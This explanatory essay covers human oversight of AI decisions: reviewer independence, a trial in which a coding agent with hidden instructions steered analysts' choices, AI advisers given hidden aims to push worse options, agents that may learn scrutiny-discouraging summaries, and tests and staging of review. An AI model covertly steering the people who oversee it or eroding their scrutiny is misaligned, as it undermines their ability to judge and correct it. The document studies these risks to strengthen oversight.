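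In the invented payment example, where a missed fraud costs €1,000 and a false alarm €50, a bank should block payments with a fraud probability above 4.8%. Suppose the model gives a payment 8%, and an analyst can phone the customer. The call has a 76% chance of lowering the probability to 1% and a 24% chance of raising it to 30%. At 1%, the bank should release the payment, because the expected loss is €10, compared with €49.50 for blocking it. At 30%, it should still block the payment. The call is therefore worth 0.76 × €39.50, or about €30, before subtracting its cost. If the model had given 40% and the call could only change that to 20% or 60%, the bank would block the payment either way and the call would be worth nothing.

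Shah and colleagues studied a model and five radiologists who had read 500 chest X-rays for five conditions. The radiologists' readings clearly improved the predictions. When misses and false alarms were treated as equally bad, the readings tended to be most useful where they improved the predictions most. But when a false alarm was treated as five times as bad as a miss, the readings changed no decisions in 18 of the 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. Even among the images on which a radiologist and the model disagreed most, about 97% would have led to the same action.

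The value of the nurse's call depends on which actions are available. The call raised the boy's estimated risk from 14% to 39%. If the agency visits every child whose risk is above 10%, the call doesn't change whether it visits him, but it can still lead the agency to go today instead of next week. An organisation that considers only whether to investigate would underestimate the call's value.

### What to record

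To run any of these tests, an organisation has to save more than the final decision:

- *What the reviewer saw.* This means the inputs, the output and the version of the model at the time. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not recreate the faulty scores afterwards, so the study depended on the scores that the county had saved.
- *What the reviewer decided.* If possible, the record should include a first judgement from before the reviewer saw the output, as well as the final one.
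- *The reason for an override.* The reviewer should name the fact, where it came from and whether anyone has verified it.
- *How the case reached the reviewer.* Random assignment makes reviewers comparable. In Allegheny County, the kinds of call varied with the day and the time, so workers on different shifts handled different cases, as *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) points out.
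- *What happened afterwards.* For decisions that hide the outcome, such as refused loans, the organisation needs another source of evidence, such as a small random sample of applicants whom it accepts despite a poor score.

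## Whether the reviewer's judgement stays independent of the AI

A reviewer who almost never overrides the AI may have reached the same answers independently, or may have just accepted the AI's answers. The records look alike in both cases, but the reviewer has checked the AI's work only in the first.

Suppose a batch of insurance claims contains 1,000 errors, and two reviewers each miss 10% of them. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer catches 90 of the 100 errors that got past the first, and 10 remain. If both miss the same errors, the second reviewer catches none of the 100. In general,

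share of errors that both miss = *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*),

where *m* is the miss rate of each reviewer and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). With *m* = 10% and *ρ* = 0.5, 55 of the 1,000 errors get through, halfway between the 10 for independent misses and the 100 for identical ones.

The same formula applies when one of the two reviewers is an AI. Both can miss the same errors because they share faulty data, or because the person starts from the AI's answer and overlooks errors they would have caught alone.

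### A trial in which a coin flip set the AI's opinion

Competent people often agree anyway, so ordinary work doesn't show how much of a person's view came from the AI. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, solved this problem by making the AI's opinion random. In their trial, which Anthropic published in October 2026, 50 data analysts each spent about an hour working with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. (An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, such as writing and running programs.)

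The analysts had to estimate how much an advisory service had raised productivity on the farms of a fictional cooperative, and then recommend whether to extend the service or end it. About 40% of members had joined. The board wanted a gain of about 3–4% but had not defined productivity, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news article. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the choices this left open:

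| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Compare how much enrolled farms and others changed over time | Compare them directly, with statistical adjustments |
| Which farms to assess | Enrolled farms | The full membership |
| How to weight farms | Each farm equally | By production |

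Both options are defensible in every row, but they can lead to opposite recommendations. Suppose 80% of farms are small and together produce 30% of the crop, and the service raises productivity by 6% on small farms and 1% on large ones. The average gain is 5% if every farm counts equally, which passes the board's test, but 2.5% if farms are weighted by production, which fails it.

For each analyst, a coin flip determined which option the agent favoured in each of four choices, and a fifth flip did the same for the final recommendation. Cornelißen (2026) explains in the German trade report *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* that the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its side, leave the data unchanged and change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way. None of the analysts suspected that someone had set the agent's position.

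Analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. A coin flip determined that option, so without any influence the figure would have been about 50%, whatever the analysts preferred. Analysts who had already taken a side switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed.

The agent's leaning had a smaller direct effect on the final recommendation, moving it by 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.069). The trial also did not establish that the agent could talk analysts into a recommendation that contradicted their own estimate. But the coin flips for the four earlier choices alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. That analysis was exploratory and the sample was small. Still, if an agent has influenced how analysts calculate the gain, it takes less argument to influence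 what they do with the result.

### What the analysts noticed

Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their choices correctly, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

The reviewers may have answered honestly. The AI agent had given them sound reasons, and people asked to justify a decision give the reasons they know. This happens without AI too. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which estate agents valued homes after seeing listing prices that researchers had manipulated. The prices swayed the professionals as much as they swayed students, but the students admitted it, while the professionals mostly insisted that they had relied on the property and their own judgement. Reviewers' own accounts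 are therefore a poor measure of how much the AI influenced them.

Many of the analysts may have had no view of their own to give up. Cornelißen reports that on 77% of the choices, the agent stated its position before the analyst had taken one. On 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent colleague might choose differently.

Analysts' research experience, education, self-rated skill and trust in AI did not reliably affect how far they followed the agent, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese news report.

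### Following the agent was not a mistake

Both options were defensible, so the analysts who followed the agent were not overrelying on it in the usual sense of accepting a wrong answer. In a different experiment, Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave AI advisers a hidden aim of promoting options that were worse for the user, such as a product with a subscription that was hard to leave. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the advisers raised the odds of preferring a worse option roughly five- to eightfold among 233 participants. More than three quarters of participants still called the advisers helpful, so people can also fail to notice when advice is against their interests.

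An employer might accept less independence in exchange for better work. IT之家 reports that in the farm trial, 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in their method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time was 90 minutes without it and 65 with it. But only 11 people worked without the agent, so 55% means about six analyses. Those 11 had also chosen to work without AI, according to 新智元. A fair comparison would have assigned people at random, because those who chose to work without AI may have differed from the other 50 in skill or motivation.

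Better evidence of such gains comes from a randomised trial at Microsoft, although the company was testing its own product. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) reports that security analysts with an agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as a control group, and that the accuracy of their verdicts improved by 77%. An email either is or isn't an attack, so it matters little whether the analyst or the agent first suggested the verdict.

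Delegating more work to an AI can also lead to more errors. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals took the same data-science test with the same agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and examined the agent's output, so they finished less. The participants chose how much to delegate, so other differences between them could partly explain these results.

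The researchers acknowledge several limits of the farm trial. They told the agent to take a side, used one task with artificial data, and recruited people who knew the methods but not farming. Almost a third of the participants had two years' experience or less in analysis, so some headlines exaggerated by calling them "top experts". The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

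An agent with no assigned leaning isn't neutral either. When the researchers ran the task this way, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If ten departments use the same model and reach the same conclusion, a director may mistake their agreement for ten independent confirmations when it is closer to one repeated opinion.

Whether the reviewer's independence matters depends on what the organisation wanted from the reviewer. A bank that needs a working program can test it. But when a board asks an analyst for a professional opinion, the analyst's signature is supposed to mean that someone other than the AI considered the alternatives.

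### Doctors and a failing AI

In the farm trial, the agent's advice was always reasonable. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when an AI goes wrong. Of the 48 participants, 38% were final-year medical students and the rest were doctors. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with an AI's answer to help.

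Participants had read that the AI was 96% accurate, but the researchers had set its answers by hand. The AI was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the on-screen image of the sound also came from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was broken.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. There were two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, so in the last block participants ended up agreeing with it 42% of the time. Half the participants gave an answer before seeing the AI's, and these first answers stayed about as accurate throughout, which indicates that the recordings had not become noticeably harder.

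The AI also did better alone than with a person when it was working well, getting 90% of the first block right by itself. A poorly performing AI made the participants' own results worse.

Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed it getting worse. DHInsights describes another study from 2026 in which doctors tended to trust an AI's classification of patients even when treatment results contradicted it.

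One person sees too few cases to notice a moderate decline in an AI's accuracy. Suppose a doctor working alone is right 80% of the time and makes errors independently of the AI. The doctor should disagree with a 90% accurate AI in about 2.6 of ten cases, and with a 60% accurate one in about 4.4. Two extra disagreements in ten could easily be chance. Over 1,000 cases, the same decline raises the number of disagreements from about 260 to 440, which is too large an increase to attribute to chance. A hospital that collects doctors' first answers can therefore detect a failure that no single doctor could recognise. Schlicker and colleagues likewise suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than individual doctors to detect malfunctions at scale.

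Even so, eight disagreements in ten should have been noticeable in the last block. The experiment can't show whether participants missed the complete failure because it came on gradually, because the mismatched image confused them, or because they were tired by then. Everyone saw the blocks in the same order, and the decline was much faster than most real declines would be. Participants also had only the recording, whereas a doctor on a ward can examine the patient.

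### What human-first order protects

The most common proposal for keeping reviewers independent is to have them give their own answer before seeing the AI's. In the heart-sound study this didn't help overall, and in the last block the human-first group got 52% right, compared with 65% for the AI-first group. With 24 people in each group and ten recordings in the block, this is weak evidence that the human-first order does harm, but there is no sign of a benefit.

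Earlier work was more encouraging. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that making people think before they see the AI's answer can reduce overreliance, and Schlicker and colleagues cite their paper as a source of the idea. In the timed logic puzzles described earlier, people working in human-first order also copied fewer of the AI's mistakes.

The results may differ because people solving a puzzle can settle a disagreement with the AI by checking its answer against the rules. Someone who hears a murmur where the AI reports a normal heart can only listen again. The human-first group in the heart study became less confident in their own first answers over the session, although those answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues suggest, tentatively, that the advertised 96% accuracy led participants to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI.

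People can also rely too little on the AI. In several of the medical datasets that Campagner and colleagues examined, clinicians who had committed to a wrong diagnosis mostly kept it when the AI was right. Having people answer before they see the AI's output therefore gives them a judgement of their own, but whether they keep it depends on whether they trust themselves or the AI more.

An organisation can use the answer a reviewer gives before seeing the AI's, without letting the reviewer revise it. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, the reviewer is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 100 yes-or-no cases, they agree on the right answer in 72 and on the wrong one in 2, and they disagree in 26. If a senior colleague with more information settles nine out of ten disagreements correctly, fewer than five of the 100 decisions will be wrong, compared with ten for the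 AI alone. This requires 126 human reviews per 100 cases, so it suits decisions where errors have serious consequences.

Judging a case before seeing the AI's output may also keep reviewers in practice. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a trial in which software developers with AI assistance understood their work less well than those without it, except when they used the AI for explanations.

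### Approval requests from AI agents

People who work with agents often act as a check in a different way. An agent may ask the user for permission before it runs a command, deletes a file or sends a message, and then wait for the user to click. Formally, a human is in the loop at every such step.

A request for approval usually shows the action, such as a command or a file edit, but not the decision that led to it. An analyst could read every line of a program that calculates yield per hectare, find no errors, and approve it without considering yield per unit of cost. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people typically make most of the decisions about what to do, while the agent makes most of the decisions about how to do it. In the farm trial, choosing a measure or a method looks like a "how"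 decision, yet it could determine what the cooperative did.

Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, points out that someone who delegates a data analysis needs to know which methods the agent used, which files it opened and whether others can reproduce the result. A short list of the choices made and the alternatives rejected would convey this better than a series of separate permission requests.

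A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users have stopped reading the requests. If two of 200 requests are harmful, a careful user approves 99% and a user who clicks "yes" every time approves 100%. The important measure is how many of the two harmful requests the user refuses, which an organisation can't learn from the approval rate.

Developers can reduce the number of approval requests so that people can give each one more attention. Users can allow a class of harmless actions in advance, or let the agent work in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can do little damage. A second model can also screen the agent's actions and stop the dangerous ones. But if the second model resembles the first, the two may miss the same problems, like the two reviewers of the insurance claims. IT之家 reports that the researchers behind the farm trial see a similar danger in safety reviews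 of AI that themselves rely on AI.

In software teams, a colleague usually reviews a proposed change before it becomes part of the program. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers before and after AI agents were introduced in their projects. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. But the same happened among 228 developers in projects without agent activity, so agents in the project don't seem to be the cause, though developers in this comparison group may still have used AI privately. Where agents were active, developers also wrote 77% longer descriptions of their changes and tested somewhat more.

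### Making the alternatives visible

In the farm trial, the agent influenced people mainly by presenting one side. The researchers therefore suggest that an agent should give the strongest argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving its own, but they did not test either remedy.

Giving the reviewer arguments for both sides makes sense when both are defensible. It is riskier when one answer is wrong, because a hurried reviewer may believe a persuasive case for it. An AI agent can also make one case stronger than the other without anyone intending it. An organisation could reduce this problem by having separate agents write the two cases and randomising which one the reviewer reads first.

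For data analysis there is a more direct method, because agents have made it easy to repeat the work. Four choices with two options each give 2⁴ = 16 versions of the farm analysis, and an agent can run them all. If 15 of them put the gain above 4%, it hardly matters who picked the method. If only eight do, the board should see this and decide what it means by productivity. Before signing an analysis, Turner wants to be able to explain how different choices might change the conclusions, and recommends standing instructions that make the agent list those choices. Any choice the agent leaves out stays hidden, so the analyst should draft a list before the agent starts.

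Reviewers also need *evidence beyond what the AI selected*. A loan officer who reads only the AI's summary of an application can't tell what it omits. Reading the bank statements, or a few pages picked at random, takes longer but can reveal an omission. Evidence from outside the file is better still. In the farm example, asking the board what it meant by productivity would have been more informative than any argument from the agent. The participants in the heart study had the original recordings but no further test, such as an ultrasound scan, to show whether they or the AI had made the mistake.

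All of this takes time, so an organisation can't require it for every decision. According to Cornelißen, Herdağdelen and colleagues propose that teams identify the decisions that need a person's own judgement and set aside time for them.

### Measuring attention and independence

Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, proposes that managers who rely on human review test it by inserting known errors among the cases and counting how many the reviewers catch. This is a consultant's opinion, not an experimental finding, but the test measures whether reviewers notice errors, which approval rates don't show.

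Measuring a catch rate precisely takes a large number of planted errors. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 has a catch rate of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. If a team catches 160 of 200, the interval narrows to between 74% and 85%. Planted errors are therefore better for judging a review process than for ranking individual reviewers.

Planted errors can also help estimate how many real errors remain. If the team catches 80% of the planted errors and finds 40 real ones, there were probably about 50 real errors, and the team missed about 10. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. A plausible summary that leaves out one important fact is harder to plant and to find than a misplaced decimal point. The best source of errors to plant is past mistakes that reviewers missed.

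Somebody has to remove any planted errors that reviewers miss before those errors affect a customer or a patient. Staff should know that such tests happen, but not when. If planted errors are much more common than real ones, reviewers may become more alert than usual, which would make the measured catch rate too high.

Some organisations may prefer to check the system by auditing finished decisions. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a proposal by a scholar named Price to test medical AI products with minimal oversight by clinicians and have experts audit random samples once the products are in use. Like other audits, this would mainly help later patients.

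Planted errors measure independence only when a question has a right answer. For questions with two defensible options, an organisation can copy the farm trial on a small scale. The AI argues for an option chosen at random, and the organisation compares how often staff choose an option when the AI favours it with how often they choose it when the AI favours the other. The gap was 72 points for the analysts. A team with a gap of 10 points is forming mostly its own views. A less intrusive method is to hide the AI's answer in a random sample of cases and check whether decisions differ from those made with the answer visible.

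One measurement isn't enough, because people change how they use a tool as they get used to it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of such tools dealt with this. They separate the effect of having the tool for the first time from the effect of having become used to it:

overall effect = immediate effect + habituation effect.

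Suppose a tool prevents four errors per 100 decisions when reviewers first get it, but after six months they check less carefully and miss three errors per 100 that they would have caught at the start. The tool then prevents a net one error per 100, although a one-week trial would have shown four. Wang and Baiocchi recommend giving people the tool at randomly staggered times. In month six, the organisation can compare reviewers who have just received it with those who have had it from the beginning.

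## Setting and revising human involvement over a project

The degree of human involvement that suits a system at launch may be wrong a year later, because reviewers get used to the tool, developers change the model, and evidence about its errors accumulates. An organisation therefore has to set the degree several times, and people make some of the most important decisions before the system handles any cases or after it has handled many.

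### Who decides at each stage

*Predictive maintenance* is the use of sensor data to warn that a machine is likely to fail. A factory that introduces it could divide the decisions like this:

| Stage | What people decide | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the problem | Whether to use AI, what it should predict, how bad a missed failure is compared with a needless repair | Managers, after asking operators and safety staff |
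| Preparing data | Which past events count as failures, which records are wrong or missing | Data specialists and the technicians who wrote the records |
| Testing | Which errors are tolerable, whether the system is good enough to try | Future users choose the test cases; someone outside the development team judges the results |
| Trial | What to do about each warning, whether to stop the trial | Operators handle the warnings; one named manager can stop the trial |
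| Full use | Which warnings to act on, when to override | Operators, with a manager responsible for the results |
| Revision | Whether to change thresholds, retrain the model or alter how much it does alone | Operators and data specialists propose; the responsible manager approves |

Leaving frontline staff out of the early stages can mean having to rebuild the system later. In *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development*, Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues (2026) analysed two engineers' diaries about building a customer-support chatbot at a software company. The first version drew its answers from the company's manuals, which often differed from how support staff solved problems in practice. The team then rebuilt the chatbot around human-written procedures. Support staff also got a tool for updating topics and recording questions the chatbot couldn't answer.

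The researchers also interviewed eight AI experts. In both sources, people negotiated who had the authority to decide as the project went on, and often went beyond their formal roles. This lets the person who knows most make a decision, but it may later be unclear who accepted a particular error rate. The study is small and relies on people's own accounts, so it shows what can happen in such projects but not how often.

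Herrmann and Pfeiffer (2023) argue in *Keeping the organization in the loop* that an organisation needs more than one person checking outputs. They describe four connected loops: using the AI, customising it, doing the original task, and responding to changes in circumstances. In the factory, an operator reads a warning, a technician opens the machine, a data specialist adjusts the threshold, and a planner knows that production will double next month. If the technician finds nothing wrong but doesn't tell the data specialist, the false alarms will continue.

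Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, describes such a project in a chassis division of about 1,500 staff at a German car manufacturer. Plant operators received the warnings and had to inspect the equipment after each one. Early on, so many warnings were false that operators began to collect them and pick out the urgent ones. They lacked the time for all the inspections, so they reduced their involvement, although no one had decided that some warnings could safely wait.

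When a warning proved unfounded, or a machine broke down without one, operators and specialists worked out why and could adjust the rules. The operators' notes helped colleagues with later warnings and supplied data for a machine-learning version. But if many people can change the rules, it becomes hard to trace why the system behaves as it does, so managers considered letting only selected users change them.

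At a pump manufacturer that Herrmann also studied, technicians and data analysts interpret warnings together, and the analysts meet the software developers every week. The analysts can therefore regularly pass on what technicians discover for use in the next version of the software.

### When an exception should become a change

In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) uses *intervention* for a temporary change, such as overriding one output, after which the AI resumes its normal work. For example, an operator could raise the pressure threshold for one pump that is about to be replaced. The change should expire automatically so that nobody has to remember to undo it.

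People can also intervene to test the AI's predictions. If the AI warns that a pump is failing and the operator has a spare ready, the operator may leave the pump running to find out whether the prediction was right. This is sensible only if a failure would do little harm, so nobody should test a warning about a patient this way. Before permanently raising the threshold for warnings, the operator could check how many past failures the system would still have caught at the higher threshold.

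If people keep having to make the same intervention, Herrmann advises reconfiguring or replacing the AI. An organisation that records the reasons for overrides can check for such repetition every month. If operators have overridden the AI ten times because a sensor reads too high in hot weather, that is a reason to correct the sensor data, which would free the operators for problems nobody has seen before.

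### How jobs change

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) is based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles around it. Anthropic was interviewing its own customers, who may have had better experiences than most companies.

虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives two examples. Law firms where AI drafts legal documents have redesigned roles so that junior and senior lawyers review the drafts together and the juniors still develop judgement. At another company, nobody caught that AI-generated financial forecasts rested on outdated assumptions until the chief investment officer discovered it.

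Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents, and hiring managers put more weight on judgement and autonomy. Anthropic is far from a typical employer, but in any organisation that uses many agents, people will eventually have to choose which outputs to read, and the organisation should make that choice part of someone's job.

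### Reducing review on evidence

An organisation with a new system seldom knows its error rate on real cases. It can start with close review and loosen it as results come in. Utah is doing this in a pilot that began in October 2026, in which software from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The software can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which limits the harm a mistake can do. Review has three stages, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*:

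| Patients | What a physician does | What this can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription first | Stops an error before it reaches the patient |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews every decision afterwards | Corrects the treatment after it has been prescribed |
| From 501 | Checks a weekly sample | Finds patterns of error, but misses most single errors |

Suppose the physicians find no errors among the first 100 patients. If the true error rate is *p* and errors are independent, the chance of such a result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

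*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%.

So a true error rate of up to about 3% remains plausible at 95% confidence. A system that gets 1% of prescriptions wrong would pass the first 100 without an error 37% of the time. For larger numbers, dividing 3 by the number of error-free cases gives almost the same limit, a shortcut known as the *rule of three*:

| Cases without an error | Error rate still plausible | Errors this would mean among 10,000 patients |
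|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

Whether 100 cases are enough depends on the error rate below which prior review is no longer worth its cost. Suppose a wrong prescription does $1,000 worth of harm on average, and a $10 review catches 90% of wrong prescriptions. By the cost rule for single cases, the review pays for itself if the error rate is above 10/900, or about 1.1%. The company would need about 270 error-free cases to be 95% confident that the rate is lower. If a wrong prescription did only $300 worth of harm, the break-even rate would be 3.7%, and 100 error-free cases would be enough. These costs are invented, but an organisation can do the same calculation with its own before it sets the stages.

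The calculation includes only errors that the reviewer notices. If physicians catch 80% of wrong prescriptions, 100 cases with no noticed errors are compatible with an error rate of 3.7%. Physicians who see the software's recommendation first may catch fewer.

A system with a good average can also work badly for one group of patients. Suppose five of the first 100 patients are pregnant, which rules out some acne treatments. Even if all five prescriptions are correct, the error rate for pregnant patients could plausibly be as high as 45%. The company could keep requiring prior approval for pregnant patients until it has seen many more of them, and loosen the requirement for everyone else.

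An error should stay in the count unless the developers have found and fixed its cause. If an organisation instead restarts the count after each error and waits for 100 correct cases in a row, even a system that is wrong 3% of the time will eventually pass, after about 670 cases on average.

Weekly samples have to be large enough to reveal a decline. If a physician checks 20 random prescriptions a week and the error rate rises to 5%, the chance of seeing at least one error is 64% in the first week and 95% within three weeks. If the service writes 500 prescriptions a week, about 75 patients will have received a wrong one by then. At an error rate of 2%, it would take about eight weeks to reach the same 95% chance. A service that can't tolerate so many errors needs a larger sample, or a review of the riskiest prescriptions before they are issued, in addition to the random checks.

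The terms of the pilot add protections that don't depend on review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) sets a 12-month term for the pilot and bars the company from using its terms of service to exclude liability for harm from the software's outputs. The agreement also specifies that it is not an endorsement by the state.

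Doctors have already disputed who should set such stages. An earlier Utah pilot lets software from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* reports that the pilot began with physicians reviewing the first 250 AI outputs. In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the board strongly recommended suspending the pilot. Consulting the board while framing the project would not have guaranteed its support, but the board could have raised its objections before the pilot affected any patient.

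### When closer review should return

An organisation should decide in advance which events will restore closer review, because people who have come to rely on a system may explain away the first signs of trouble. For the acne service, these could include:

- *A new version of the model or its instructions.* The error-free cases are evidence about the old version. Developers can run both versions on past cases, and physicians can examine the ones where they differ. If that is 3% of 10,000 cases, there are 300 to review.
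- *A new kind of patient or treatment.* Adding tablets to the list of treatments should bring back prior approval for tablets, even if the software has prescribed creams well for years.
- *Too many errors in the sample.* If the accepted error rate is 0.5%, two or more errors among 60 checked prescriptions would happen by chance less than 4% of the time.
- *One serious injury.* The company should stop similar prescriptions until it knows the cause, without waiting for a second injury to make the statistics convincing.
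- *A failure of the monitoring itself.* If physicians skip the weekly check, or pharmacies stop reporting problems, an absence of bad news means nothing.

Restoring review takes staff, because checking all 500 weekly prescriptions at five minutes each would take 42 hours, compared with less than two for a sample of 20. If the physicians have moved to other work, the company has to write fewer prescriptions or send patients elsewhere until it can find reviewers. Its reviewers may also no longer be able to do the job.

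### Losing the skill to oversee

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes over the ordinary work and leaves people to deal with its failures. These are the hardest cases, and operators have less practice at handling them than before. Bainbridge also warned that the first people to supervise an automated process may do well only because they used to run it by hand, which their successors won't have done.

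Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this argument to AI agents. Supervising an agent means following a long plan, judging each step and staying alert through many routine approvals. They claim that overseeing agents wears down the abilities it requires. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers train an agent on users' approvals, tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, and the agent learns to write smooth summaries that discourage scrutiny. Training on checked outcomes would reduce this danger.

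The position paper draws on other people's research, some of which is only indirect evidence. For instance, a change in brain activity while people write essays with AI doesn't show that reviewers miss more errors. Measurements of professionals at work are more informative.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four centres in Poland, before and after the centres introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these patients in the three months before the introduction and 22.4% in the three months after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors were experienced, so a lack of training doesn't explain the drop. But the researchers did not assign patients at random, and the mix of patients examined without AI, or the doctors' workload,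 may have changed over the same months.

Some skills fade more than others. Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a flight simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' hand flying was a little rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next step and recognising failed instruments. People who review AI output need this second kind of skill, because they have to understand a situation and notice when something is wrong.

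Mitchell and colleagues list many countermeasures. The table gives the main ones, along with practice on past cases, and what each is likely to cost:

| Countermeasure | Cost |
|---|---|
| Staff regularly do some cases without AI | Slower work, and more errors on those cases |
| Staff practise on past cases with known outcomes | Working time, and somebody has to prepare the cases |
| Staff rotate between reviewing and other work | More handovers and training |
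| Reviewers take enforced breaks | More reviewers for the same number of cases |
| Managers track review times and override rates | Workplace surveillance, and reviewers may adapt to the measure |
| Reviewers have no output targets | Fewer cases closed per day |

Suppose a team handles 1,000 cases a month, and its decisions are right 90% of the time with AI and 80% without. Doing a tenth of the cases without AI would cause ten extra errors a month. The team can avoid most of these by running the AI in the background and showing its answer only after the reviewer has decided. A colleague then settles any disagreements between the two, so the main drawback is the extra time. Reviewers can also practise on past cases, which harms nobody and lets them learn the right answer at once, as they rarely can in live work.

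An organisation only needs to preserve the skills that people would use to notice a failure and keep essential work going until someone repairs it. If stock software breaks down, for example, staff need to know how to place a sensible order, but they don't need to remember the formula. A hospital has to be able to examine patients while the AI is down, whereas a shop can probably wait a few hours for the repair.

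Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people must authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Both the objection and the reply are predictions, but an organisation can check how its own staff are adapting by testing them without AI once or twice a year and comparing the results with those from before the system was introduced.

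### What the law requires

The law limits how far some organisations can reduce human involvement, whatever their evidence shows. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring and in assessing people's creditworthiness. Developers must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The oversight has to match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, so Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve every decision. AI that detects financial fraud is exempt from the credit category, so a bank may face stricter rules for its loan model than for its fraud model.

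These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU agreed that year to postpone them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person affected can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

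The EU's Court of Justice interpreted Article 22 of the GDPR broadly in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A lender therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by having a clerk click to approve the result.

Reducing review in stages can change the legal basis of a system that is otherwise the same. While a loan officer genuinely considers every application, the decisions aren't solely automated. Once the lender checks only a weekly sample, most refusals are solely automated, and the lender needs one of the exceptions and a way for applicants to reach a person.

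The UK has taken a more permissive approach since February 2026. Organisations may generally automate significant decisions, with stricter limits when the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. In return, Article 22C of the UK GDPR requires organisations to tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", so here too a formal signature isn't enough to avoid these requirements.

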